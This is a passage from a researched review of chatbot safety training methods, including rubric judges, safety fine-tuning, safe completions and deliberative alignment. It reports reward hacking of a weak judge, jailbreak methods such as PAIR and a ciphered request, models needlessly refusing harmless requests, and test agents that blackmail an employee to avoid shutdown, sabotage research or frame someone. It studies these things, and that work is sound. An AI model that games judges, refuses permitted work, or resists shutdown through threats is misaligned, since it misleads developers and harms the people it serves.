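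Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues did this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One judge model scored its replies during training, and a panel of three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored them again without affecting the training. When the training judge was the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini, its scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Among the medical criteria that the training judge had only just begun to mark as satisfied, the share that all three panel judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training.

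The judge typically erred by accepting replies that met only part of a criterion, reading in points the reply never stated, or giving credit for touching on the right subject. A judge of moral replies could easily make the same mistakes, for example by marking a reply as encouraging the user to look out for others just because it contains the word "others".

A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the problem, and the panel then rejected between 15% and 21% of the new credits in medicine. But the criteria were also a problem, even with this judge. Judges using them preferred the trained model, while judges comparing overall quality preferred the original. Training had improved completeness and other criteria that a reply can meet by including something, but factual accuracy, relevance and conciseness had declined. This is the closest evidence on whether reciting the rule is rewarded, and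 it suggests that rewarding a model for mentioning the right things leads it to mention more of them but makes its replies worse overall.

*Autorubric* (2026) reports a similar tendency in a model trained on criteria for following instructions. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but still did not meet some about content and facts.

A second judge is therefore a useful but imperfect check. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge with a constant bias scores replies too high or too low by the same amount throughout training. If one judge's scores rise while a stronger judge's fall, constant bias can't be the reason, and the model has probably learned to exploit the first judge. However, two judges may agree because both favour long or flattering replies.

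Researchers also use model judges to check finished chatbots against their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on prompts designed for each rule, with a model from the same company judging each answer. Anthropic's models followed the company's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. For Google, the researchers used Sparrow's 23 rules from 2022, so its figure is weak evidence of how well Google's newer models follow their own instructions. Averaging over judges from all three companies gave similar results, which suggests that the judges weren't simply favouring their own company's models.

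Some low scores were the judges' fault. One OpenAI rule required the assistant to help prevent imminent harm, but also to give a disclaimer and only generic advice. The judges failed replies that explained how to perform CPR, which could save the person's life, because they followed the rule's wording and missed its purpose. They were more reliable on a rule that refusals should be short and "never be preachy". Most models other than OpenAI's did badly on it, and the researchers read those models' refusals and confirmed that they were often long and could come across as judgmental.

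*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which is designed to prevent such misreadings. The test has 596 prompts, each with a short note on what following the rule would mean in that case. People labelled sample replies to each prompt, and the researchers checked that the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reached the same verdicts. The grader scores each reply five times from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking 87% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%.

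The model that did the grading also got the highest score. Guo and Wolfe's checks against human labels make it unlikely that self-grading explains the whole gap to GPT-4o, but it could easily account for the two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking. They caution against relying too much on the absolute scores, because the prompts are mostly simple and aren't weighted by how often such situations arise.

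## Explicit rules compared with training on safe replies alone

The main alternative to writing out a rule is direct safety fine-tuning, in which developers train a chatbot on examples or ratings of safe replies and leave it to pick up the norms behind them. The response-only version of Prost, which performed modestly worse than the version that wrote rules, was a small example of this approach. Direct safety fine-tuning was widespread by 2023, and the question for developers is whether a rule still helps a model trained this way.

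### How direct safety fine-tuning works

Training usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good replies, as the response-only Prost did. For a context *c* and an approved reply *u*, training makes the reply more probable by lowering the loss

L = −log p(u | c)

When a model is trained on safe replies alone, the loss contains no term for a rule. For example, the training data might pair the confession about the overdose with an approved reply that urges the speaker to call for help next time. From thousands of such pairs, the model may learn that people should look out for others. It may also learn a narrower pattern that fits the same data, such as mentioning an ambulance whenever someone mentions drugs.

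The second stage uses preferences. People or another model choose between pairs of replies, and a reward model *R* learns to predict the choices, usually on the assumption that

P(u₁ beats u₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(c, u₂) − R(c, u₁)))

A reply that the reward model scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. These scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of replies. In both methods, the training data record which reply won but not why, so the norm stays implicit.

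A chatbot trained on safe replies alone needs no extra step before it answers, and it cannot choose the wrong rule. But Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023), in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, point out that a developer who discovers a new kind of message that draws unsafe replies has to collect examples and train the chatbot again. Rules often exist before those examples do. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Chinese authorities issued urgent safety guidance for it in March 2026, when there was hardly any suitable training data.

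The chatbot also picks up whatever else the examples have in common. SaFeRDialogues reports that a chatbot trained only on its collection of graceful responses to complaints about unsafe remarks apologised too much.

### DialGuide's safety experiment

Gupta and colleagues, whose guidelines pair a condition with an action, came closest to a clean test. They started from DialBart0, a version of the language model BART already trained on many dialogue tasks, and tested it on conversations from ProsocialDialog with and without guidelines, before and after further training. They trained another copy to answer from rules of thumb. They also gave guidelines and three worked examples to OPT-30B, a much larger model, without further training.

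Three crowd workers judged each system's replies to 100 test conversations, answering yes or no to whether each reply made sense, was safe and, where applicable, followed the guideline. A reply counted as unsafe if it was toxic or immoral, responded inappropriately to harmful content, or gave unsafe advice.

| Model | Given at test time | Safe | Makes sense | Follows the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
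| DialBart0, no further training | Nothing | 83.0% | 68.3% | – |
| DialBart0, no further training | Guideline | 89.3% | 65.0% | 56.7% |
| OPT-30B, three examples | Guideline | 89.3% | 83.7% | 71.7% |
| DialBart0, trained on safe replies | Nothing | 92.3% | 86.3% | – |
| DialBart0, trained with rules of thumb | Rule of thumb | 91.3% | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| DialBart0, trained with guidelines | Guideline | 93.0% | 87.7% | 89.3% |

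After training, the guideline made almost no difference to safety. Each percentage is based on 300 yes-or-no answers, so 92.3% is 277 "safe" votes, 93.0% is 279 and 91.3% is 274. Even if all the answers were independent, the difference between two of these percentages would have a margin of error of about four points either way. The workers also agreed only moderately with one another (agreement scores were about 0.4). A small benefit from guidelines is still possible, but there is no sign of a large one in these results.

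The model trained with guidelines had also trained on friendly conversations, while the response-only model had not, which further complicates the comparison. Gupta and colleagues trained a matched version using just safety conversations and their guidelines, but evaluated it only with automatic scoring. A safety classifier passed 92.8% of its replies, compared with 92.2% for the response-only model. The same classifier passed only 90.7% of the human-written replies to these conversations, so the 0.6-point difference between the models means very little.

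The guideline helped more with the model without further training, whose share of safe replies rose by 6.3 points. If the answers were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. The actual chance is higher because three workers judged each reply. The classifier's ratings showed a similar rise over all 379 test conversations, from 86.3% to 91.7% safe, so the effect is probably real.

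In one conversation, the speaker said that some people, including their own family, deserve to suffer. Without a guideline, DialBart0 agreed and added, "Everyone deserves to suffer." Given a guideline to suggest being more optimistic and communicative, it clumsily objected that the speaker shouldn't put those people down even if they deserved it. The guideline corrected the reply's stance, but the untrained model's replies still made sense only about two thirds of the time.

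The rule and the training seem to fix many of the same replies. Alone, the rule raised safety by 6.3 points and the training by 9.3. Together they raised it to 93.0%, short of the nearly 99% expected if the gains had added up. Some of the shortfall may be due to workers who would reject a few replies whatever a chatbot wrote.

These results are also the best case for guidelines, because the models in this safety experiment received the gold guideline at test time rather than a generated or retrieved one.

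### Control over what the reply says

Guidelines made a much bigger difference to the content of the replies. A classifier that checks whether a reply follows a guideline passed 47.0% of replies from the response-only model, which had never seen the guidelines, and 96.0% of replies from the matched version that had. Most of the response-only model's remaining replies were safe without following the guideline.

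In one test conversation, a person talks about ending it all and says that nobody loves them. The response-only model answered as if the person wanted to move on, with advice about being honest with oneself. The gold guideline was to tell people with suicidal thoughts that things can improve. Given this guideline, the trained model advised the person to talk to someone and said they could have a better life. The rule of thumb for this conversation was "You should work on your personal issues", and the reply based on it told the person to "take a step back and work on yourself".

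The quality of the advice thus depended on the quality of the sentence the model received. This helps a developer who knows exactly what the chatbot should tell someone in a crisis. Training on safe replies makes a sensible answer more likely but doesn't let the developer choose that answer.

Gupta and colleagues argue that guidelines give more control than rules of thumb, which are often very general. According to their classifier, 61.7% of the rule-of-thumb model's replies followed the guideline, far fewer than with guidelines. Human judges found a much smaller difference, 86.0% against 89.3%, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

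The results on friendly conversation were similar. Judges found that 93.3% of replies made sense when the model had no guideline, 94.0% when it had the gold guideline, and 93.0% when it first wrote its own. The last setup is the closest to Prost's. Writing a guideline didn't improve the replies, but it gave developers a sentence describing the intent behind each reply, and 90.0% of the replies followed it.

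Slightly fewer replies made sense with retrieved guidelines (90.3%). Gupta and colleagues then trained another version in which a random guideline replaced the right one in 20% of the examples, to teach the model not to rely on poorly matched guidelines. This raised the share of replies that made sense to 91.3%, but the model also ignored some good guidelines, and the share of replies that followed the guideline fell from 90.0% to 84.7%.

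### Example conversations in place of rules

A third option is to leave the model unchanged and put examples of safe replies in its prompt. For each new message, Meade and colleagues retrieved the ten most similar of the 42,000 training conversations in ProsocialDialog and placed them before the message. The model then continued the text in the manner of the examples. The norm is implicit, as in direct fine-tuning, but a developer can change the chatbot's behaviour without training, by changing the collection of examples.

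They compared this with several other methods on DiaSafety, a set of messages that tend to provoke unsafe replies. All the methods used OPT-6.7B, a 6.7-billion-parameter language model. The fine-tuned version was trained on ProsocialDialog and SaFeRDialogues, mixed with three collections of ordinary conversation so that it wouldn't apologise all the time.

| OPT-6.7B | Safe, judged in context | Non-toxic, judged alone | Relevant to the message | Average win rate |
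|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8% | 74.4% | 88.0% | 42.9% |
| Fine-tuned on safe replies | 74.2% | 94.5% | 73.5% | 41.9% |
| Ten retrieved examples | 77.6% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 69.1% |

The first column comes from a classifier that reads the conversation as well as the reply. By that measure, retrieved examples did slightly better than fine-tuning. A toxicity detector that reads only the reply ranked fine-tuning higher. Meade and colleagues suspect that the detector wrongly flags replies that confront a prejudice, because such replies often have to mention the prejudice.

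Fine-tuning also made the replies less relevant. Asked whether Black people are genetically inferior, the fine-tuned model called the question a bit racist and proposed an intervention "for this friend", although nobody had mentioned a friend. With retrieved examples, the model asked what the speaker was trying to prove and said it was wrong to think of anyone as inferior. When GPT-3.5 chose between pairs of replies, it strongly favoured those produced with retrieved examples, but Meade and colleagues caution against relying on these win rates.

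Human judges compared the replies of a larger model, OPT-30B, with and without retrieved examples. On 150 conversations from DiaSafety, they found the replies with examples more prosocial in 56.7% of cases and those without in 14.4%. On ProsocialDialog, the figures were 71.1% and 8.7%, but the judges found the replies without examples more engaging in 45.8% of cases and those with examples more engaging in 35.3%.

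Meade and colleagues suggest trying rules of thumb, because reading one sentence takes far less computation than reading ten conversations, but they didn't test them. Their examples were still based on rules, since crowd workers had used rules of thumb to write the replies in ProsocialDialog. The experiment shows that a model can learn a norm from examples in its prompt about as well as from training, but not whether a single stated rule would have had the same effect.

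Gupta and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the rules, because their matched models differ only in whether they had guidelines. But they studied a small model with ideal guidelines. The test of Canary's rules with GPT-3 used generated rules, but its baseline had no safety training. None of these experiments compares the replies of a strong, safety-trained chatbot when it is given a generated rule of thumb, a general instruction to encourage good behaviour, or neither.

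### Written policies in the prompt against safety training

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use stronger models, but they replace the rule of thumb with a developer's own written policy. Most also test harmful requests, such as asking for help with a crime, rather than confessions or quarrels.

Wu and colleagues tested three models, each in several versions. One version had a safety policy in its system prompt, and another had fine-tuning on safe replies based on the same policy. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, where a jailbreak is a request disguised to get past a model's safeguards:

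| Version | Harmful replies to plain requests | Harmful replies to jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4% | 61.6% | 94.4% | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.4% | 38.2% | 85.2% | 44.9 |
| Fine-tuned on safe replies | 0.3% | 15.7% | 81.6% | 38.0 |
| PolicyAlign | 0% | 13.9% | 88.8% | 44.6 |

The first two columns average two tests each, and the last averages three tests of knowledge and reasoning. For plain requests, the policy in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning. It was much weaker against jailbreaks, but it did not reduce the model's general ability. The other two models showed the same overall pattern for safety and general ability. The policy in the prompt made all three models refuse more harmless requests. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, answered only 68.8% of harmless requests, fewer than after fine-tuning.

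PolicyAlign, the researchers' own method, uses the rule during training and then removes it. Another model, such as GPT-5.4, reads the policy and invents requests that would violate it. A filter keeps those for which the policy changes the model's reply most. Two copies of the model then work on each request. The teacher sees the policy *r* and the student doesn't, and at every word of the student's reply, training reduces the gap

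D_KL( p(u | c) ‖ p(u | r, c) )

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the student gives high probability to words that the teacher considers unlikely. The student thus learns to reply as if it had been given the policy. All three models gave fewer harmful replies after this training than after fine-tuning on ready-made safe replies, and they answered more of the harmless requests. A written rule can therefore be useful in training even if the finished chatbot isn't given it. Wu and colleagues tested only single messages, so the result may not hold in long conversations.

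A policy in the prompt can also backfire. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, gave three models a detailed list of safety rules and told them to reason about the relevant ones before answering. They attacked the models with PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording a harmful request until the target model complies. On a scale from 0 to 100, the harmfulness of the replies fell from 69.3 to 41.2 for Deepthought-8B, which is built to reason before answering, but rose from 38.4 to 63.8 for Llama-3-8B, which isn't. All three models also became less helpful with harmless requests. Jin and colleagues suspect that a long list makes a model look for matches with the listed dangers and neglect others. A short general rule with a few worked cases did better than the long list on every model.

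They also fine-tuned two of the models on 500 harmful requests. One version learned to answer each with the same stock refusal, and the other learned to reason over the written rules before answering. Training on the stock refusal made the models safer in every test, but it also made them refuse many harmless requests. It is a crude form of direct training, so beating it is weak evidence of how rules would compare with training on thoughtful replies.

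Training also holds up better than instructions at setting a chatbot's manner. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personalities, including a loving one and one devoted to human flourishing. They put the statements in a system prompt for one version of each model and trained them into another. When a user's message told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally, the prompted versions often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained ones mostly stayed in character.

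A language model judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also rated the trained versions more coherent in 89.2% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B and 93.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 56.5% for Gemma 3 4B. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the example replies used in training, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own.

### Safe completions

Training on safe replies alone has changed since 2023. Developers used to train chatbots mainly on when to refuse, which gave the chatbots little practice at writing replies that are both safe and useful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this weakness with two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the one that sounded more suspicious. The information was equally dangerous, but the model had learned to respond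 according to the user's apparent intent.

OpenAI's newer method, safe completions, trains the model on the safety of its own output. In the supervised stage, a model receives the safety policy with the request and writes its reasoning and a reply. The training example omits the policy from the input. The replies take one of three forms: a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, or a polite refusal with a reason and an alternative. GPT-5 gave the third kind of reply to the fireworks question, declining to give the specifications, pointing to professional standards and offering to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

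In the reinforcement learning stage, one model scores the reply's safety *s* and another its helpfulness *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

When a reply's reward is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, a very low score on either one keeps the reward low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full answer to a dangerous question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, so its reward is 0.09. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.10, about as low as the dangerous answer's. General guidance that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.60.

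Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one with safe completions, and had reviewers compare their replies to requests connected with illicit behaviour. The reviewers used their own judgment, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%. The safe-completion model's share of clearly unsafe replies was a third lower.

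Helpfulness, as scored by automatic graders on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts, rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal a 1 and any reply with safety advice at least a 2. The graders also marked slightly more replies as unsafe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think these unsafe replies did less harm.

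OpenAI uses safe completions in its GPT-5 models. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work on replies that explain a refusal and offer a safer alternative. Its own method keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive.

Safe completions are direct training in that the chatbot gets no rule when it answers, but the written policy still shapes the training examples and the safety score. Both models in Yuan and colleagues' experiment had learned from a policy, so the experiment compares two kinds of safe reply and does not test the value of stating a rule.

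Safe completions also have a different aim from rules of thumb. The helpfulness score rewards a reply for serving the user's goals and well-being. The safety policy accounts for other people's interests, covering matters such as illicit behaviour, hate speech and private data. Someone who admits to walking away from a person who had overdosed isn't asking for anything dangerous, so a sympathetic reply that never mentions calling for help could score well on both helpfulness and safety.

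## Reasoning models that recall written policies before answering

Prost generated a rule of thumb and then a reply that followed from it. OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, which date from 2024, do something similar with the company's safety policies. OpenAI trained them to recall the relevant part of a policy in the chain of thought they write before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, describes the method.

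Guan and colleagues developed deliberative alignment to fix two weaknesses of ordinary safety training. A model without a reasoning step has to answer at once, even when a request is borderline or disguised. It also has to infer the rules from examples.

### From a policy to a trained model

The training goes through these steps:

1. Developers collect requests and give each one a safety category, such as self-harm or illicit behaviour.
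2. They put the policy for that category into the system prompt of a reasoning model that has so far trained only to be helpful.
3. The model writes its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then an answer.
4. A judge, another language model that can read the policy, scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
5. They delete the policy text, which leaves the request, the reasoning and the answer.
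6. They fine-tune the model on these examples.
7. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on safety requests, and a reward model that can read the policy scores its work.

Nobody has to write or label an answer by hand. The fifth step is what makes the model learn the policy. If *r* is the policy, *c* the request, *z* the reasoning and *u* the reply, the examples come from p(z, u | r, c), but the fine-tuning minimises

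L = −log p(z, u | c) = −log p(z | c) − log p(u | z, c)

The policy *r* no longer appears, so the model must have learned its contents to predict reasoning that cites it. Methods such as OpenAI's rule-based rewards and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model judges replies by written principles, use rules to score or choose replies but don't teach the model their text.

OpenAI gives an example from its o1 model. A user asks, in a simple cipher, how to take payments for an adult website without the police tracing them, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request and notes that running such a site might be legal. It then focuses on the user's wish to avoid the police, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and concludes that the cipher is an attempt to get around the policy. It replies only, "I'm sorry, but I can't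 comply with that."

### How this differs from Prost

Prost learned from almost as many rules as replies, whereas in deliberative alignment the developer writes one policy per category, which covers thousands of requests. This gives the developer much more control over the rules. The policies also cover a narrower subject, mostly requests that a model should refuse or handle with care, and may contain nothing about someone who regrets a quarrel.

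Prost's rule is a single finished sentence, and the reply follows directly from it. A reasoning model can instead try applying one rule, find that it doesn't quite fit and move on to another, as o1 did with the legality of the website.

A model that has learned the policy also needs no rule generator or search. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, point out that putting the full policy in the prompt makes the input long and the answer slow, and that a model can overlook an instruction in it. As with Canary, the disadvantage is that the developer can't edit the rules directly and has to retrain the model after a policy change, although here a model writes the new training examples.

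Finally, Prost often repeated the norm to the user, whereas a model trained with deliberative alignment recalls the rule in its reasoning, which a developer can hide. The policy can also govern how the reply is worded, as OpenAI's instruction not to preach does.

### Results for o1

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that o1 was better at resisting disguised harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes an automatic grader for such tests. It checks whether a reply breaks the company's policy and whether the model complied with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program.

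A gain on both counts is unusual, but o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show what the policy contributed. Guan and colleagues also ran ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see what each one does, and concluded that fine-tuning gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety and that reinforcement learning refines the reasoning. Both stages use the policy, so the ablations don't separate its effect from that of reasoning.

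The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Deliberative Alignment* that o1 did somewhat better with more time to reason, which suggests that the reasoning itself matters. He also points out that the disguised requests targeted models that don't reason. Attackers will probably look for weaknesses in the reasoning, so o1's lead in 2024 may overstate how well the method holds up.

### An open version with 1,000 examples

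OpenAI's training data is private. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is an open reconstruction of the supervised part of the method, without the reinforcement learning.

They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 public collections and removed near-duplicates until about 41,000 remained. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories, based on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. GPT-4o sorted the requests into the categories. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, then wrote reasoning and an answer for each request, with the matching policy in its prompt.

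GPT-4o scored every example on whether it was safe, whether it applied only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was sound and fitted the answer. About 6% of the examples, 2,368 in all, received full marks on all three. The researchers then thinned out the most common categories and sources to reach a final set of 1,000.

They used this set to train five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All five had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they had learned to imitate its reasoning. The share of safe replies rose by 40 points on average, while scores on general reasoning tests fell by 1.1 points. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors.

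The 40-point gain is partly due to a low starting point. Before training, the smallest distilled model gave safe replies to only 35.8% of test requests, compared with 81.6% for its ordinary version. On average, the five trained models beat the ordinary versions by about 10 points, which is still a good result for 1,000 examples.

### Separating the policy from the reasoning

Wang and colleagues also deleted the reasoning from the 1,000 examples and trained on the requests and answers alone. They did this with three distilled reasoning models and with three ordinary models, which answer directly. These are the shares of safe replies, averaged over four tests:

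| Model | Before training | Trained with reasoning | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| Reasoning, Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| Reasoning, Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Ordinary, Qwen 1.5B | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Ordinary, Qwen 7B | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Ordinary, Llama 8B | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

The written reasoning clearly helped the reasoning models, but it helped the larger ones less. The answers alone produced about a third of the full gain in the smallest model and almost nine tenths of it in the largest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and all three are tiny by 2026 standards.

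The ordinary models did better without the reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar output style disrupted the safety behavior these models already had. However, the scores measure only safety, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

This experiment removes the reasoning but keeps the influence of the policy, since DeepSeek-R1 was shown the policy when it wrote all the answers. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the policy itself by comparing STAR-1 with SafeChain, an earlier dataset whose reasoning doesn't cite any policy. On the two smaller reasoning models, training on 1,000 SafeChain examples raised the share of safe replies to about 67%, and training on all 40,000 raised it to 71%. Training on the 1,000 STAR-1 examples raised it to 92%.

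Strict filtering explains part of that lead. When the researchers used lower-scoring STAR-1 examples, the share was 80%, still 13 points above the small SafeChain sample. Different teams built the two datasets, so the policy may not explain all of the remaining difference. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which training on examples with simple reasoning made models comparably safe, so a model may not need to work through a policy clause by clause.

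Jin and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on either stock refusals or reasoning over a detailed policy, also trained a third version on reasoning from a short general rule, such as to reflect well on social norms and the law, together with a few worked cases. The figures below are the harmfulness of replies to disguised requests, from 0 to 100, averaged over two kinds of attack:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Deepthought-8B |
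|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 54.8 |
| Stock refusal | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Reasoning over a detailed policy | 23.7 | 48.2 |
| Reasoning from a short rule and cases | 19.1 | 45.3 |

The detailed policy did worse than the short rule with cases on both models. Reasoning of either kind protected Deepthought-8B much less than the stock refusal did. The experiment was a small imitation of OpenAI's method, with 500 examples and no reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence about o1. However, the short rule with cases had also done better when placed in the prompt.

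The evidence therefore supports a contribution from both the reasoning and the policy, though the numbers are firmer for the reasoning. None of these experiments had one strong model reason about the same requests with and without the policy and then trained identical student models on the two sets, which would be the cleanest test.

### Needless refusals

All 1,000 requests in STAR-1 are harmful, and models trained on it became too cautious. Two of them answered only 68.9% of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. To correct this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the harmful requests into harmless ones with a similar structure, and added as many as 915 of these, with suitable answers, to the training data. The models then answered 78.1% of the harmless requests, but the share of safe replies to harmful ones fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Reasoning about a policy did not remove this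 trade-off at this scale, although OpenAI reports that o1 avoids it.

Jin and colleagues found that training on reasoning made models refuse more harmless requests, though the increase was much smaller than when they put the rules in the prompt. It was also smaller for models that learned from cases than for those that learned from the detailed policy. They give the example of a lecturer who wants an exercise in which students attack a simple, self-hosted website. A model following a rule against writing any attack code would refuse, while a person would ask whether anyone could be harmed.

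Jin and colleagues went on to develop a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model on its own reasoning from a short rule and cases. The method rewards the model for handling an unsafe request correctly and for reasoning well, and penalises it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Without this penalty, the model could simply learn to refuse more, because most of the training requests are ones it should refuse. They report safer replies and fewer needless refusals, with little change in general ability.

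### What a student keeps from its base model

OpenAI trained a reasoning model on examples that a model of the same kind had written. Open versions of this method often use a strong reasoning model as the teacher and a weaker, ordinary model as the student. Pathmanathan and Huang tested how well safety carries over from teacher to student, using the 41,000 requests behind STAR-1, seven teachers, and six students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

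Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers also made students less capable. One student with 14 billion parameters lost between 48% and 57% of its score on general ability tests after learning from the reasoning of a teacher with 1.5 billion, evidently because it had learned to reason like a much weaker model.

The student models learned the reasoning style but did not become consistently safe, and their unsafe replies usually contained reasoning too. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight replies to each harmful request in their tests. For a significant share of the requests where a single reply had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe, so whether a user got a safe answer depended partly on chance.

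To find out where the unsafe replies came from, the researchers compared each student with its base model, the same model before the training. They measured how differently the two predicted each successive word fragment *t* of a reply, and averaged over its length *N*, which includes the request:

D = (1/N) Σₙ D_KL( p_student(· | t₁…tₙ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | t₁…tₙ₋₁) )

This average was lower for unsafe replies, so the student had written them much as its base model might have. The pattern was clearer in the models' internal activations, where the student resembled its base model more at the end of an unsafe reply than at the end of a safe one.

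Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour is left over from the base model. That is plausible, but the measurements don't prove it. The training added refusals that cite a policy, so these would look unlike the base model's output whatever caused the failures.

Either way, the measure is useful for blocking attacks. When the researchers drew eight replies and kept the one whose activations were least like the base model's, successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on three tests, and by 22% to 48% after a further stage of reinforcement learning. Choosing among the eight at random made almost no difference. Before the reinforcement learning, the selection lowered the students' scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test, which is more than the "minimal loss" the researchers describe. The model must also generate eight replies for every one a user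 reads.

### Teaching the reasons behind rules

Mowshowitz has a more basic objection, which better training on the same policy wouldn't resolve. He thinks deliberative alignment is a good way to stop a model that already shares its developers' aims from making mistakes within a written framework. But if the aims or the rules are wrong, the model will only do the wrong thing more carefully. Someone also has to write rules worth following in every case, including those nobody foresaw.

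Anthropic has tried to reduce this dependence on rules by explaining them. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company was moving from a simple list of principles towards teaching its Claude models why they should act in certain ways. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the models' intended behaviour, says the aim is for a model to understand the considerations well enough to construct the rules itself. Anthropic keeps some absolute prohibitions in the document and tries to explain the reasons for them.

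In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training on good behaviour with training on the reasons for it. They measured how an AI agent acts in three invented dilemmas. In the first, the agent learns from company emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair. In the second, the agent can sabotage research, and in the third, it can frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three.

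The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant faced a similar dilemma and did the right thing. They then generated a second set with an extra system prompt that told the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed this prompt before training, as OpenAI removes its policy. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but in the second it also explained its ethical reasons.

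| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| Good behaviour with reasons, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The assistant makes the same final choice in the first two kinds of training data, so the difference between 15% and 3% must come from the rest of the reply. The results were similar when the researchers cut all the sets to 8,000 conversations.

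The advice conversations are the closest to those in ProsocialDialog. In them, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant discusses what to do. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The rewriting may have improved more than the reasons in the replies, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues measured what an agent does in a crisis and did not test whether people found the advice helpful.

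These reasons appear in the reply the user reads, because the researchers switched off the model's separate reasoning for this experiment. Deliberative alignment instead trains the reasoning before the reply. The two approaches could be complementary, but Kutasov and colleagues did not compare them.

The wider range of situations may matter as much as the reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

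Kutasov and colleagues also taught a model the constitution directly, by training it on invented documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Documents taught the content better than question-and-answer conversations did.

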